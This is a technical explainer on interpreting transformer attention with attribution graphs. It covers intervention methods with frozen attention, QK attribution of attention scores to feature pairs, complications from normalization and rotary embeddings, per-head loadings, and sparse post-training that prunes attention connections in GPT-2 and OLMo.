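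| Remove the query feature that gives the first token its score | 0 | −0.381 |
| Remove the feature that lowers the second token's score from 2 to 0 | 0 | −0.381 |
| Halve the first token's information, leaving its score alone | −0.440 | −0.440 |
| Halve a feature that supplies both the first token's information and its score | −0.440 | −0.515 |

The frozen edges predict the numbers in the middle column. When the attention pattern can change, the real model's behavior can differ from the graph's predictions even if every edge is correct by its own definition. A graph can also get the direction of an effect right and its size wrong, as in the last row, where halving the feature reduces both the information and the head's attention to it.

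In their interventions, Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention patterns fixed at their values from an unperturbed run. In their main technique, *constrained patching*, they calculate the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, hold them at those values, and run the model onward from the end of the range. This prevents the change from causing further changes within the range. In an alternative, *iterative patching*, they recompute the features inside the range, so effects can spread from one layer to the next. This captures more of a feature's influence, but errors accumulate as the transcoder repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations.

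Fixing attention limits what a successful test can establish. With the patterns fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is nearly the same linear calculation in the real model as in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues say in their appendix that the experiments are therefore "nearly forced" to confirm direct edges. Confirmation is guaranteed if the patched range ends at the layer where the target reads. Effects further along the path are more informative. Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting a word. Suppressing A will suppress B almost automatically, but C or the word may not respond as the graph predicts.

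Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed each feature in a graph and measured how much the later features changed. The changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. This is fairly strong evidence that the graph identifies which features affect which others, given the attention patterns. It isn't evidence about how features affect the attention patterns, because the researchers kept the patterns fixed in these experiments too.

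The circuit-tracer library uses iterative patching by default. It also offers constrained patching and *direct-effects patching*, which prevents other features from responding. Hanna and colleagues prompted Gemma-2 2B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They reversed the features for Texas, strongly activated features for California, and constrained the change to layers 16 to 21. The model's top answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". They don't specify whether attention patterns stay fixed during interventions, so the demonstration shows that these features affect the answer, but not whether they do so partly by redirecting attention.

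Running the same intervention twice, once with the attention patterns fixed and once with them free, would show how much of the effect depends on changed attention. Hanna and Ameisen made a similar comparison for features in their study of "a" and "an". They increased the activation of features for the planned word, such as "accountant", first with other features free to respond and then with those features frozen. The increase greatly improved the larger models' ability to produce "an" when the other features could respond, but did harm as often as it helped when they were frozen. Hanna and Ameisen concluded that the planned-word features work largely through other features that promote the article.

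### Testing the local replacement model as a whole

Ameisen and colleagues also tested how well the local replacement model as a whole predicts the original model's response to small changes. They made the same change to both models at one token position, either adding a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, adding a random vector, or altering a feature in an earlier layer. At each later layer, they subtracted the unperturbed activations from the perturbed ones to get a vector for the effect in each model.

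One layer after the change, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction, and a normalized mean squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would have an error of exactly 0.4 relative to their squared length, so the effects were probably still fairly similar in size and differed mostly in direction.

The agreement gets worse over later layers. Errors in direction grow gradually, and by similar amounts for transcoders of different sizes. Errors in magnitude can grow far more, especially with larger transcoders. Per-layer transcoders show the same pattern, though their error is smaller after one layer and grows somewhat faster after several. A graph may therefore predict effects on the final output poorly even when it predicts effects on nearby features well.

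Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalization denominators cause the errors in magnitude. In the original model, a change that increases the norm of the residual stream also increases the next block's denominator, which dampens the effect. The local replacement model keeps the old denominator, so the effect isn't dampened and can grow from layer to layer. This would explain why the magnitudes diverge while the directions remain correlated, but they don't report a test of it.

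These figures don't measure the error from freezing attention. According to a footnote in the appendix, Ameisen and colleagues froze the attention patterns in the original model as well as in the replacement. Both models therefore used identical patterns, and the comparison excluded any effect that depends on a change in attention. The cosine of 0.8 describes agreement with a model whose attention can't respond to the perturbation. Measuring agreement with the unmodified model would require repeating the tests without freezing its attention.

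## Splitting an attention score into pairs of query and key features

Gradients of an attention pattern become unreliable when the softmax is saturated. The attention score, which a head computes before the softmax, is easier to divide among features. The score is *bilinear* in the residual streams at the query and key positions, which means that it is linear in either stream when the other is held fixed. An analyst can therefore expand it into terms that add up to it exactly, without using a gradient. Kamath and colleagues use this property to attribute scores to pairs of features, one from each position, in a method they call *QK attribution*.

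### Multiplying out the score

Kamath and colleagues start with a sparse autoencoder for the residual stream at each layer. At every position, the stream is the sum of a feature part, a bias and an error. For query position $q$ and key position $k$,

$$x_q = f_q + b + \varepsilon_q, \qquad x_k = f_k + b + \varepsilon_k$$

The feature part $f$ is the sum of the active features' decoder vectors, each multiplied by its activation. The bias $b$ is a learned vector that the SAE adds at every position in every text. The error $\varepsilon$ is the rest of the stream, so both equations are exact.

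With $W_{QK}$ standing for $W_Q^TW_K$, and without the constant that most models divide by, the score is

$$s_{qk} = (f_q + b + \varepsilon_q)^T\, W_{QK}\,(f_k + b + \varepsilon_k)$$

Multiplying three parts by three parts gives nine kinds of term:

| | Key features | Key bias | Key error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Query features** | Matches between particular features at the two positions | Same for every key | Known query features with unexplained content at the key |
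| **Query bias** | Attention that the key attracts whatever the query token is | Same for every key | Attention that unexplained content at the key attracts from any query |
| **Query error** | Unexplained content at the query with known key features | Same for every key | Unexplained content at both positions |

The term in the top left corner is itself a sum over pairs of features:

$$f_q^T\, W_{QK}\, f_k = \sum_i \sum_j a_i^q\, a_j^k\,\left(d_i^T\, W_{QK}\, d_j\right)$$

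Here $a_i^q$ is the activation of feature $i$ at the query position, $a_j^k$ is the activation of feature $j$ at the key position, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are their decoder vectors. The factor in parentheses is the pair's weight. It comes from the parameters of the model and the SAE, and its sign determines whether the pair raises or lowers the score. The activations depend on the prompt, and a pair contributes only when both features are active.

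All nine kinds of term add up to the score because multiplication distributes over addition. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) gives a similar expansion but leaves out the SAE's error, so its four kinds of term add up only to the score that the SAE's reconstruction would produce.

### Two matches in one score

Suppose that, in a story set in a hospital, a head attends from the token "she" to "Maria", the name of a surgeon. Two features are active at "she", one for female pronouns and one for hospital settings. Two are active at "Maria", one for women's names and one for medical workers. The invented contributions to the score are:

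| | Woman's name | Medical worker | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Female pronoun** | 2.4 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| **Hospital setting** | 0.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| **Query bias** | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| **Column total** | 3.2 | 1.7 | 4.9 |

The terms that involve an error add another 0.3, and the terms with the key bias are zero in this example, so the score is 5.2.

The row and column totals are *marginal* contributions. The marginal of a query or key feature is the sum of its terms with everything at the other position. Because the score is linear in each position separately, the marginal is exactly how much the score would fall if that feature were removed (ignoring any error terms that involve it). Removing the pronoun feature, for example, would lower the score by 2.5, to 2.7.

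Adding a marginal from one position to a marginal from the other counts one pair twice, because that pair belongs to both a row and a column. Removing the pronoun feature and the woman's-name feature together lowers the score by 2.5 + 3.2 − 2.4 = 3.3, since their shared 2.4 can be removed only once. Edin and colleagues halve gradients at such products to avoid this double counting. The full table lists each pair once, so it doesn't have this problem.

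Marginals also hide which features match. In the table, nearly all of the pair contributions come from two separate matches, pronoun with name and hospital with medical worker. A different head could have the same marginals without any specific matching:

| | Woman's name | Medical worker | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Female pronoun** | 1.46 | 1.04 | 2.5 |
| **Hospital setting** | 0.94 | 0.66 | 1.6 |
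| **Column total** | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.1 |

Every entry in this second table is a row strength multiplied by a column strength, so one row is a multiple of the other and the table has *rank* 1. The first table's feature rows, (2.4, 0.1) and (0.0, 1.6), aren't multiples of each other, so those four entries have rank 2. The difference would matter on another prompt where only the pronoun feature was active at the query and only the medical-worker feature at the key. That pair would contribute 0.1 with the first table and 1.04 with the second.

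Kamath and colleagues found a table with rank of at least 2 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a head matched a repeated first name and, independently, names of aunts and uncles. A table's rank can be much higher, but it can't exceed the length of the head's query and key vectors, often 64 or 128, because every pair of features interacts through them. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out in *HeadVis* that high rank makes a head harder to describe than a transcoder feature, which reads along one direction and writes along another.

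### Terms that the softmax cancels

If the same amount $c$ is added to the score of every key, the attention pattern doesn't change:

$$\frac{e^{s_k + c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{s_k}}{e^c \sum_j e^{s_j}} = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The key bias is the same vector at every position, so all three terms in its column are the same for every key and cancel. (Normalization and rotary embeddings both break this equality, as explained below.) An analyst who ranks terms by size might put one of these first even though it has no effect on where the head attends.

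The sign of a score is also uninformative by itself. Liu and Deng averaged the scores between SAE features in each layer and found that they were mostly positive in the middle layers of Gemma-2-9B but negative in almost every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They note that these results don't contradict each other, because only differences between keys affect the pattern.

Other terms cancel between particular keys. Suppose the hospital story also mentions Anna, a patient. The woman's-name feature is equally active at "Anna", but the medical-worker feature isn't active there:

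| Term | "Maria" | "Anna" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female pronoun with woman's name | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Female pronoun with medical worker | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Hospital setting with medical worker | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Query bias with woman's name | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Error terms | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| **Score** | **5.2** | **3.2** | **2.0** |

If these are the only two keys, "Maria" receives 88% of the attention. Its advantage over the other key comes mostly from the match between the hospital setting and the medical worker. The largest term in its score, 2.4, contributes nothing to this advantage, but it would matter in a comparison with a token such as "the", which has no name feature.

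### Normalization

The normalization before an attention block divides the residual stream by its size. Most models also multiply each entry by a learned scale, and some subtract the mean and add a bias. Kamath and colleagues make this step linear, apply it to each feature's vector, and then multiply out the score. Any bias in the normalization layer is combined with the SAE's bias.

With the denominators $n_q$ and $n_k$ fixed at their values on the prompt, every term in the table is divided by $n_qn_k$, and the terms still add up to the score. The query denominator divides every key's score equally, so a larger $n_q$ flattens the pattern as a higher softmax temperature does. The key denominator differs between positions, so the key-bias terms differ slightly from key to key and no longer cancel completely.

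Fixing the denominators also hides any effect a feature has on attention by changing them. Suppose a feature at "Maria" has no interaction with this head, but increases $n_k$ by 10%. Without the feature, the score would be 5.2 × 1.1, or 5.72. The feature has lowered the score by 0.52, but all its entries in the table are zero.

An analyst who calculates pair weights without running a prompt doesn't have the normalization denominators. Liu and Deng instead normalize each feature's decoder vector separately, which is an approximation because the model normalizes the whole stream at once. They compared the resulting scores with unnormalized ones for 128 heads in Gemma-2-9B. The rank correlations averaged between 0.88 and 0.99, depending on the layer and on whether they ranked query or key features. The choice between these two approximations therefore has little effect on the ranking of features.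 The test doesn't show how close either ranking is to one calculated with the model's real denominators.

### Rotary position embeddings

In older models such as GPT-2, a token's position enters the residual stream as a vector added to its embedding. It can appear in the table of terms like anything else in the stream. Most recent open models use *rotary position embeddings* (RoPE), which the stream doesn't contain. Each head rotates its query and key vectors by angles proportional to their positions before taking the dot product. Rotating both vectors by the same angle doesn't change their dot product, so only the distance $\Delta$ between the two tokens matters:

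$$s_{qk} = x_q^T\, W_Q^T\, R_\Delta\, W_K\, x_k$$

Here $R_\Delta$ is the rotation for that distance. Kamath and colleagues give their formulas for attention without RoPE and note that the same approach extends to RoPE. On a given prompt, the distance is known, so $W_Q^TR_\Delta W_K$ replaces $W_{QK}$ and the terms still add up exactly to the score. However, the weight of a feature pair now varies with distance, and the plain $W_{QK}$ gives only its value at distance zero, as *SVD-Attention* (2026) explains.

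*HiSA* (2026), a paper on making attention sparser, shows how much the distance can matter. RoPE divides the query and key vectors into two-dimensional components and rotates each component at its own speed. The score is the sum of their contributions:

$$s_{qk} = \sum_l \left\|q^{(l)}\right\|\left\|k^{(l)}\right\|\cos\left(\varphi^{(l)} + \Delta\,\theta_l\right)$$

The lengths and the angle $\varphi^{(l)}$ between the unrotated components depend on content, while $\Delta\theta_l$ depends on position. The fastest component turns by about one radian per token. Suppose the 2.4 for the pronoun and the name is the value at distance zero, and comes entirely from one component in which the two are perfectly aligned:

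| Distance in tokens | Fast component (1 radian per token) | Slow component (0.01 radians per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 2.40 |
| 3 | −2.38 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 2.07 | 1.30 |

With the fast component, the same two features raise the attention score at one distance and lower it at another. Their contribution can't be split into a content part and a position part, because both are inside the cosine. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) criticizes RoPE for this mixing and proposes an alternative embedding. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* keeps a single matrix per head by moving the rotation into the token vectors.

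RoPE also makes the product of the query bias and the key bias depend on distance, so it no longer cancels and can make a head attend to nearby tokens whatever they are. *Attention-Feature Tables in Gemma 2 Residual Streams* treats an SAE's decoder bias as the average residual stream and calculates this product at various distances for the heads in one layer of Gemma 2 2B. One head seems to attend mostly to the previous token, while the product falls off more slowly with distance for the others.

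### Ten thousand pairs per score

Ameisen and colleagues had already suggested attributing scores to pairs of features, and warned of a "quadratic explosion in complexity". If a hundred features are active at each position, every score splits into 100 × 100 = 10,000 feature pairs. A 20-token prompt has 210 scores per head, because each query position can attend to itself and every earlier position, so one head has 2.1 million pairs. A model with 18 layers of 16 heads has about 600 million. The ordinary attribution graph for a prompt of this length has about 2,000 features and at most two million edges between them.

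The results are harder to interpret than to compute. To fill in one table, software multiplies each active feature's decoder vector by the query or key matrix once, then takes the dot products. Luger and colleagues do this in real time for any query-key pair that a user selects, with a dictionary of 10 million features. To make the results easier to read, Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size. They also provide the marginals, which reduce 10,000 pairs to 200 numbers but don't show which query features interact with which key features. They choose which heads and positions to inspect by finding the heads that carried an important edge in the attribution graph.

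Tables made from weights alone are much larger, because they include every feature, not just those active on a given prompt. *Attention-Feature Tables in Gemma 2 Residual Streams* uses an SAE with about 16,000 features, so each head's table has more than 250 million entries. The calculation ignores RoPE. In one head, many of the largest entries pair a feature with itself, such as legal terms with legal terms, which would make the head attend to text on the same subject. In another, the largest entry is negative and pairs a key feature for the Hall of Fame with a query feature for numerical lists, which has no obvious purpose. Some large entries may pair features that rarely occur in the same text, but there is no way to tell without activations.

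Liu and Deng tested whether such weights predict anything about real attention. They applied a softmax to each row of a head's table, as if every key feature were competing for attention, and selected query features that gave more than 95% of their simulated attention to ten key features. They then removed one of these query features at a token where it was highly active and measured the change in the head's attention from that token. For comparison, they removed another feature with a similar decoder length at the same position. The selected feature had the larger effect in 93% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model and layer. For key features that attracted attention from many queries, the figure was 88% to 98%. The weights can therefore identify features that affect attention, but the experiment didn't test whether the individual pair contributions have the right sizes.

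### Forerunners in 2024

Kamath and colleagues present QK attribution as a fuller development of an existing strategy. In 2024, three projects used versions of that strategy on GPT-2 Small, an open model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer.

In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues wrote the residual stream as a sum of features from all earlier layers, and expanded the attention score into pairs of these features. They first traced an output back with the attention patterns fixed. They then chose important attention scores, attributed each one to feature pairs, and traced those features back. These steps could be repeated for the attention that contributed to the earlier features.

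One prompt contained the word "WebM" twice. At the second "Web", a head attended to the "M" after the first "Web" and copied it. The feature pairs that contributed most to the attention score combined a query feature for "Web" with a key feature for tokens preceded by "Web". Another head attended to square brackets whatever the current token was. Most of its score came from a bias interacting with bracket features, so a search restricted to feature pairs would have missed the main reason for its attention.

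Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on what attention layers write to the residual stream and applied them to a well-studied task in which the model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". Their QK analysis traced a path through three heads. An early head writes a feature at the second "John", a middle head copies it to the end of the prompt, and a later head uses it in its query. To analyze the part of the later head's score that came through this path, they placed the middle head's OV matrix in front of the later head's $W_{QK}$ and multiplied out the terms.

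Eight feature pairs explained 62% of the variance in these contributions over 100 prompts, while all the entries involving an error explained about 15%. The pairs also acted differently on two kinds of prompt that earlier work had treated alike. They raised attention to the name after "and" when the repeated name had first appeared before "and", but lowered it when the repeated name had first appeared after "and".

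Wynroe and Sharkey took a different approach in *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024). They reasoned that ordinary SAEs waste capacity on parts of the stream that don't affect attention, and on differences among scores so low that the softmax reduces them all to nearly zero. They trained one transcoder for queries and another for keys, with 2,400 features each, to reproduce a layer's attention patterns. This gave a table with one entry for each combination of query feature, key feature and head, or about 69 million entries (2,400 × 2,400 × 12). They then trained a *mask*, which multiplies each entry by a learned number, with a penalty that pushed these numbers toward zero unless they were needed to reproduce the patterns.

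In each of the three layers Wynroe and Sharkey tried, between 25,000 and 51,000 entries survived, and the patterns remained accurate. The reduction is less dramatic than it looks, because 80% to 95% of the features never became active and removing their entries did not affect the patterns. Among the features that did become active, the mask removed 80% to 90% of pairs. The method has to build the full table before reducing it, and Wynroe and Sharkey worried that this could prevent it from working on larger models.

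Kamath and colleagues mainly added a systematic link between QK attribution and attribution graphs. Ge and colleagues had isolated a circuit for the "John and Mary" task, picked out its pivotal heads and attributed their scores. Kamath and colleagues calculated how much each head contributed to every edge in a graph, then used QK attribution to examine the heads with the largest shares. They didn't train a dictionary for the purpose or learn a mask. They also applied the method to a commercial model.

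### From a score to an explanation

QK attribution explains a single score, but the attention pattern depends on the scores of all the keys. In the hospital example, suppose a feature for patients is active at "Anna" and contributes −1.0 when paired with the hospital setting. Anna's score falls from 3.2 to 2.2, and Maria's share of the attention rises from 88% to 95%. The table for "Maria" doesn't change, so an analyst has to find the negative entry in the table for "Anna" to explain the rise.

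Kamath and colleagues can calculate the tables for every key, including negative terms, but they find the inhibitory effects that matter by inspection because they have no automatic way to pick them out. Luger and colleagues have the same difficulty a year later. They have only examined one query-key pair at a time, so they would not see it if a head attended to one kind of token when present and to another kind otherwise, which a head could do just by giving the first kind higher scores.

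A table for one prompt may also suggest a rule that is too broad. Luger and colleagues studied a head that attends between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The attributions paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the three remaining digits. This pair seemed to cover every year from 1000 to 1999, but when they tried each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

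Reconstruction errors enter the score from both positions. If the error were a tenth of the stream at each position and pointed in the same direction as the rest, the explained parts would supply 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the score. Terms with an error on one side would supply 18%, and the term with errors on both sides 1%. The errors' share could be smaller or larger than this, because an SAE learns to reconstruct the whole stream and a head reads only part of it. A small error can change the score a lot if it lies in directions that the head reads.

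Error terms can also matter more for the pattern than for the score. In the original comparison between "Maria" and "Anna", they make up 6% of Maria's score but 15% of the difference between the two tokens' scores.

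## Which heads carried an edge

A model with 18 layers of 16 heads computes about 60,000 attention scores on a 20-token prompt. QK attribution can expand any of them, but most are unrelated to the edge an analyst wants to explain. In the acronym example, many heads may attend from the end of the prompt to "Digital", but only some of them move the information that the features promoting "D" respond to. Another head might attend to the same word just as strongly and copy its part of speech. Expanding that head's score would correctly explain why it attends to "Digital", but the edge doesn't depend on that attention.

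A standard attribution graph doesn't show which heads to expand, because each edge sums the effects of all the paths between its two features. Kamath and colleagues point out that on many prompts the crux of the computation is which heads carried an edge and why they attended where they did. The 2024 work on "John and Mary" prompts could start from an earlier manual analysis that had identified the important heads, but most prompts have no such analysis.

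### Counting the paths

With ten attention layers of 16 heads each between two features, there are $17^{10}$, or about 2 trillion, sequences of heads and residual steps. The choice of tokens to visit on the way multiplies the count again. For two tokens ten positions apart, the numbers are:

| Heads in the path | Sequences of heads | Paths, counting the tokens visited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 160 |
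| 2 | 11,520 | 126,720 |
| 3 | 491,520 | about 32 million |
| 10 | about 1.1 trillion | about 100 quadrillion |

An analyst who checks only the 160 single-head paths may miss a large total contribution from long chains. One long chain often contributes little because it multiplies many pattern weights, none larger than 1, but there are very many such chains.

Cross-layer transcoders don't remove the problem, because there are still heads between each of a feature's writes and the target. A feature that writes before each of the ten attention layers has about 6% more sequences of heads leading to the target than one that writes only at the start.

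Dunefsky and colleagues' greedy search lists paths but keeps only the few strongest at each step. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) describes the same kind of search for models trained on data from individual cells. A search like this drops any path that looks weak at any stage, so it can miss the combined influence of thousands of weak paths. Kamath and colleagues think a search algorithm could plausibly find the important paths, but they leave that for future work.

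Golimblevskaia and colleagues avoid the count by scoring only what each head moves directly to the target feature. Their scores identify a head and a token, but not which feature at that token mattered or how it got there.

### Features at every layer

Kamath and colleagues put features at every layer of the model, so that an edge never crosses more than one attention layer. They call this *checkpointing*. An influence that spans ten layers becomes a chain of ten edges, each with only 16 heads to credit, so an analyst has 160 numbers to look at for that chain. The other combinations of heads still exist, but they now run through different nodes of the graph, each of which is a feature that a person can try to interpret.

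They experimented with three ways of doing this:

- multi-token transcoders, which replace attention layers with features that combinations of heads carry between tokens;
- SAEs on the output of each attention layer, whose features join the transcoder features in the graph;
- SAEs on the residual stream at each layer, with gradients linking features in adjacent layers.

They chose residual-stream SAEs because, with the other two options, each layer adds its own reconstruction error to the stream. The total error was larger with those options, and error nodes came to dominate the attributions. Residual-stream SAEs instead reconstruct the whole stream separately at each layer.

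The drawback is that attribution through the MLPs is no longer linear. The original MLP still sits between two layers of residual-stream features, so only a gradient can link them. Kamath and colleagues warn that the resulting attributions may be impossible to interpret or may hold only for the prompt at hand. Dunefsky and colleagues had turned to transcoders to avoid this problem.

The graph also gets longer, because a feature that persists in the residual stream for ten layers appears as a chain of nodes, where a cross-layer transcoder might have needed only one. The extra length is probably worthwhile when the difficulty of a prompt lies in where the model attends, but it may not be when the difficulty lies in an MLP, as in recalling a fact.

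### Computing a head loading

Take a source feature at key position $k$, with activation $a_s$ and decoder vector $v_s$, and a target feature one layer later at query position $q$, with activation $a_t$ and decoder vector $v_t$. The *head loading* of head $h$ is the amount it contributed to the edge between them:

$$L_h = a_s\,a_t\left(v_t^T\,W_O^hW_V^h\,v_s\right)A^h_{qk}$$

The head's OV circuit transforms the source vector, and the dot product with $v_t$ measures how strongly the result points toward the target. The pattern weight and the two activations then scale this product. The loadings of all the heads in the layer add up to the part of the edge that attention carried. When both features are at the same token, the edge also has a part that went through the MLP and a part that stayed in the residual stream.

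For example, suppose the source's activation is 4, the target's is 2, and four heads attend to the source token. The OV gain is the factor in parentheses.

| Head | Pattern weight | OV gain | Loading | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 4 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 2.4 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 4 × 2 × 0.2 × 1.0 = 1.6 | 53% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 4 × 2 × 0.5 × (−0.25) = −1.0 | −33% |
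| **All heads** | | | **3.0** | **100%** |

Head 3 attends to the source token most strongly but contributes nothing to the target. Head 2 gives the token only a fifth of its attention but still contributes two-thirds as much as head 1. The analyst would expand the attention scores of heads 1 and 2 for this pair of positions. Head 4 may also be worth examining, since its contribution to the target is negative.

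The formula for transcoder graphs instead uses the target's encoder vector and leaves out its activation. A transcoder's encoder is part of a replacement for the MLP, but Kamath and colleagues see an SAE's encoder as only a tool for finding which features are active, so they ignore it and use decoder vectors at both ends. The factor $a_t$ is the same for every head, so it doesn't change each head's share of an edge, but it gives more weight to edges into strongly active features. As a result, the edges into a feature no longer add up to its preactivation.

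The formula also counts only the direct path from the head to the target. If the MLP comes after the attention block, a head's output can also reach the target through that layer's MLP. The MLP's response to that output can depend on everything else in the residual stream, so no fixed matrix describes this route.

The tool from Luger and colleagues takes one head and two tokens, and lists the pairs of features that the head's OV circuit connects most strongly. A head loading is much the same calculation, but it takes a pair of features and compares the heads. The tool can also rank every head in the model by how strongly it attends from one token to another.

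They used this ranking to find out why a feature for Zambia was active at the word "a" in a text about a trip there. The only earlier word connected with the country was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. They found a head that attended from "a" to that word and whose OV circuit wrote the Zambian features. They needed to check the OV circuit because a ranking by attention alone would have put head 3 at the top of the table above.

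A loading describes what a head did on one prompt, which may be a small part of what it does. The head that Luger and colleagues found attending between the two tokens of a year also attends between the pieces of long words. Earlier work had described it as measuring line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. An analyst who found it in a graph about dates would probably have called it a "year head". Kamath and colleagues label heads by their role on the prompt under study, and say they don't expect that to be a head's only role.

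### Blocking one head at a time

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, keep the cross-layer transcoders and the long edges that come with them. They find a head's share of an edge by subtraction. They compute the edge normally, then compute it again with an extra stop-gradient on the head, which blocks every path through it:

$$\text{share of } h \;=\; A_{s\to t} \;-\; A_{s\to t}^{\,\text{with } h \text{ blocked}}$$

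The blocked component can be a whole head or a single *key-query pair*, which is one head's connection between two tokens. Backpropagation sums all the remaining paths without listing them, so the number of paths doesn't matter. The MLPs stay linear because transcoders still replace them.

The shares behave differently from head loadings when heads work in sequence. Consider again an edge of 1.5 that consists of 1.6 through head 1, −0.4 through head 2, and 0.3 through a chain of two further heads, 3 and 4:

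| Blocked component | Edge that remains | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | −0.1 | 1.6 |
| Head 2 | 1.9 | −0.4 |
| Head 3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Head 4 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

The shares total 1.8, more than the edge, because the chain counts toward both head 3 and head 4. The table doesn't show that these two heads depend on each other, but blocking both at once would, since the edge would again fall by only 0.3. With features at every layer, the path from head 3 to head 4 would pass through a node, and the two heads would appear on successive edges.

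Blocking a head in this calculation also differs from switching it off in the running model. The attention patterns stay at their recorded values, so later heads can't shift their attention to make up for the loss.

Subtraction can require a lot of computation because every component needs its own modified backward pass. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so a nine-token prompt has 6,480 key-query pairs. Draye and colleagues needed several hours per graph. They also think a complete list of shares would be hard to understand, because dozens of attention components typically carry each edge in an ordinary model.

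### Training a model to attend less

Their solution is to change the model. They take one that has already finished its normal training and train it further to use as few attention connections as possible. Each head gets a gate for every query-key pair, which is either open (1) or closed (0). The head draws the gate at random, with a probability that depends on the attention score:

$$G_{qk}\sim\text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(s_{qk})\big), \qquad \text{output}_q=\sum_k G_{qk}\,A_{qk}\,W_OW_V\,x_k$$

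Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. A closed gate cuts the connection completely, which the softmax can't do by itself because it gives every key some weight. The gates act after the softmax, so the remaining weights don't have to sum to 1, and a head can attend to no tokens at all.

The training minimizes the expected number of open gates, subject to a limit on the *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. A multiplier adjusts the pressure to close gates, increasing it while the loss is under the limit and easing it when the loss goes over. Draye and colleagues also penalize departures from the original model's predictions.

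A simpler way to make attention sparse is to let each query keep a fixed number of keys, such as the five with the highest scores. Draye and colleagues rejected this because it breaks a model that has already finished training and imposes the same number on every query. Even one key per query would have been far more than their GPT-2 ended up using:

| Model | Original loss | Loss after sparse training | Connections still in use |
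|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.48 | about 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | about 2.29 | 0.44% |

OLMo-7B is an open model with 7 billion parameters. The increases in loss mean that GPT-2 gives the correct next token about 2% less probability on average, and OLMo about 4% less. OLMo largely kept its performance on standard benchmarks. Training took a week on one H100 for GPT-2 and two weeks for OLMo. GPT-2 processed only 64 tokens at a time and OLMo 512, but in a preliminary test, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a window of 8,192 tokens and about 0.4% of its connections found facts hidden in long texts as accurately as the ordinary version.

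Fewer components account for the sparse models' behavior. In one test, GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters. Draye and colleagues ranked the heads by importance and kept only as many as they needed to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right letter. That took 61 heads in the original model and nine in the sparse one. Across their tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention connections.

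To build attribution graphs, the researchers trained cross-layer transcoders on the original and sparse versions of GPT-2. Doing the same for OLMo would have taken too much compute. In ten graphs, they counted the components needed to reach 90% of the attribution behind an edge. The sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. Sparse training had closed all but about one in 450 connections. The much smaller reduction in key-query pairs suggests that a minority of connections already carried most of each edge in the original model.

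Closed gates also cut the time to produce a graph from hours to minutes, because a closed pair contributes exactly zero and the software can skip it. The evidence from graphs is still limited to ten examples on a model with 124 million parameters.

### The opposite of "large"

Draye and colleagues give the example prompt 'The opposite of "large" is "', which the sparse GPT-2 continues with "small". Most of the pruned graph's 82 features fall into a few groups, including features for opposition, size, and text inside quotation marks or brackets. The size features at "large" connect directly to the logit for "small". A standard graph would show this connection without explaining how "large" led to its opposite.

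Five key-query pairs, each in a different late-layer head, carry 80% of this connection. All five heads read from "large" and write to the last token, so they work in parallel. In the original GPT-2, reaching 80% takes more than 40 heads.

With only five pairs left, Draye and colleagues could trace which features influenced the query and key vectors to explain why the heads attended to "large". The query depends mainly on features for quoted text at the last token, and the key on features for size and opposition. In their interpretation, the model has already marked "large" as the word to reverse, the five heads attend to the marked word, and their OV circuits turn its representation into that of "small".

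They consider this consistent with Kamath and colleagues' results for a French antonym prompt, where features for "opposite" acted on the query side. In both accounts, a limited set of heads carries the connection and features for opposition help direct those heads, but the accounts differ on which side of the score the features act.

### Does the sparse model explain the original?

Sparse attention isn't automatically easier to interpret. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues tested the idea that sparse attention highlights the words that influence a model's output. On three text classification tasks, they found only a weak relationship between each input word and the internal vector at the same position, whether or not the attention was sparse. A head that attends to one position may therefore be reading information that came from another, as with the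 Zambian feature at the word "a". Draye and colleagues partly avoid this problem by tracing features instead of assuming that a position represents its word. They also caution against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

A more serious objection is that all these results describe the retrained model. Two models can predict text about equally well but compute their predictions differently. The five heads explain how the original GPT-2 finds the opposite of "large" only if the original uses them in the same way.

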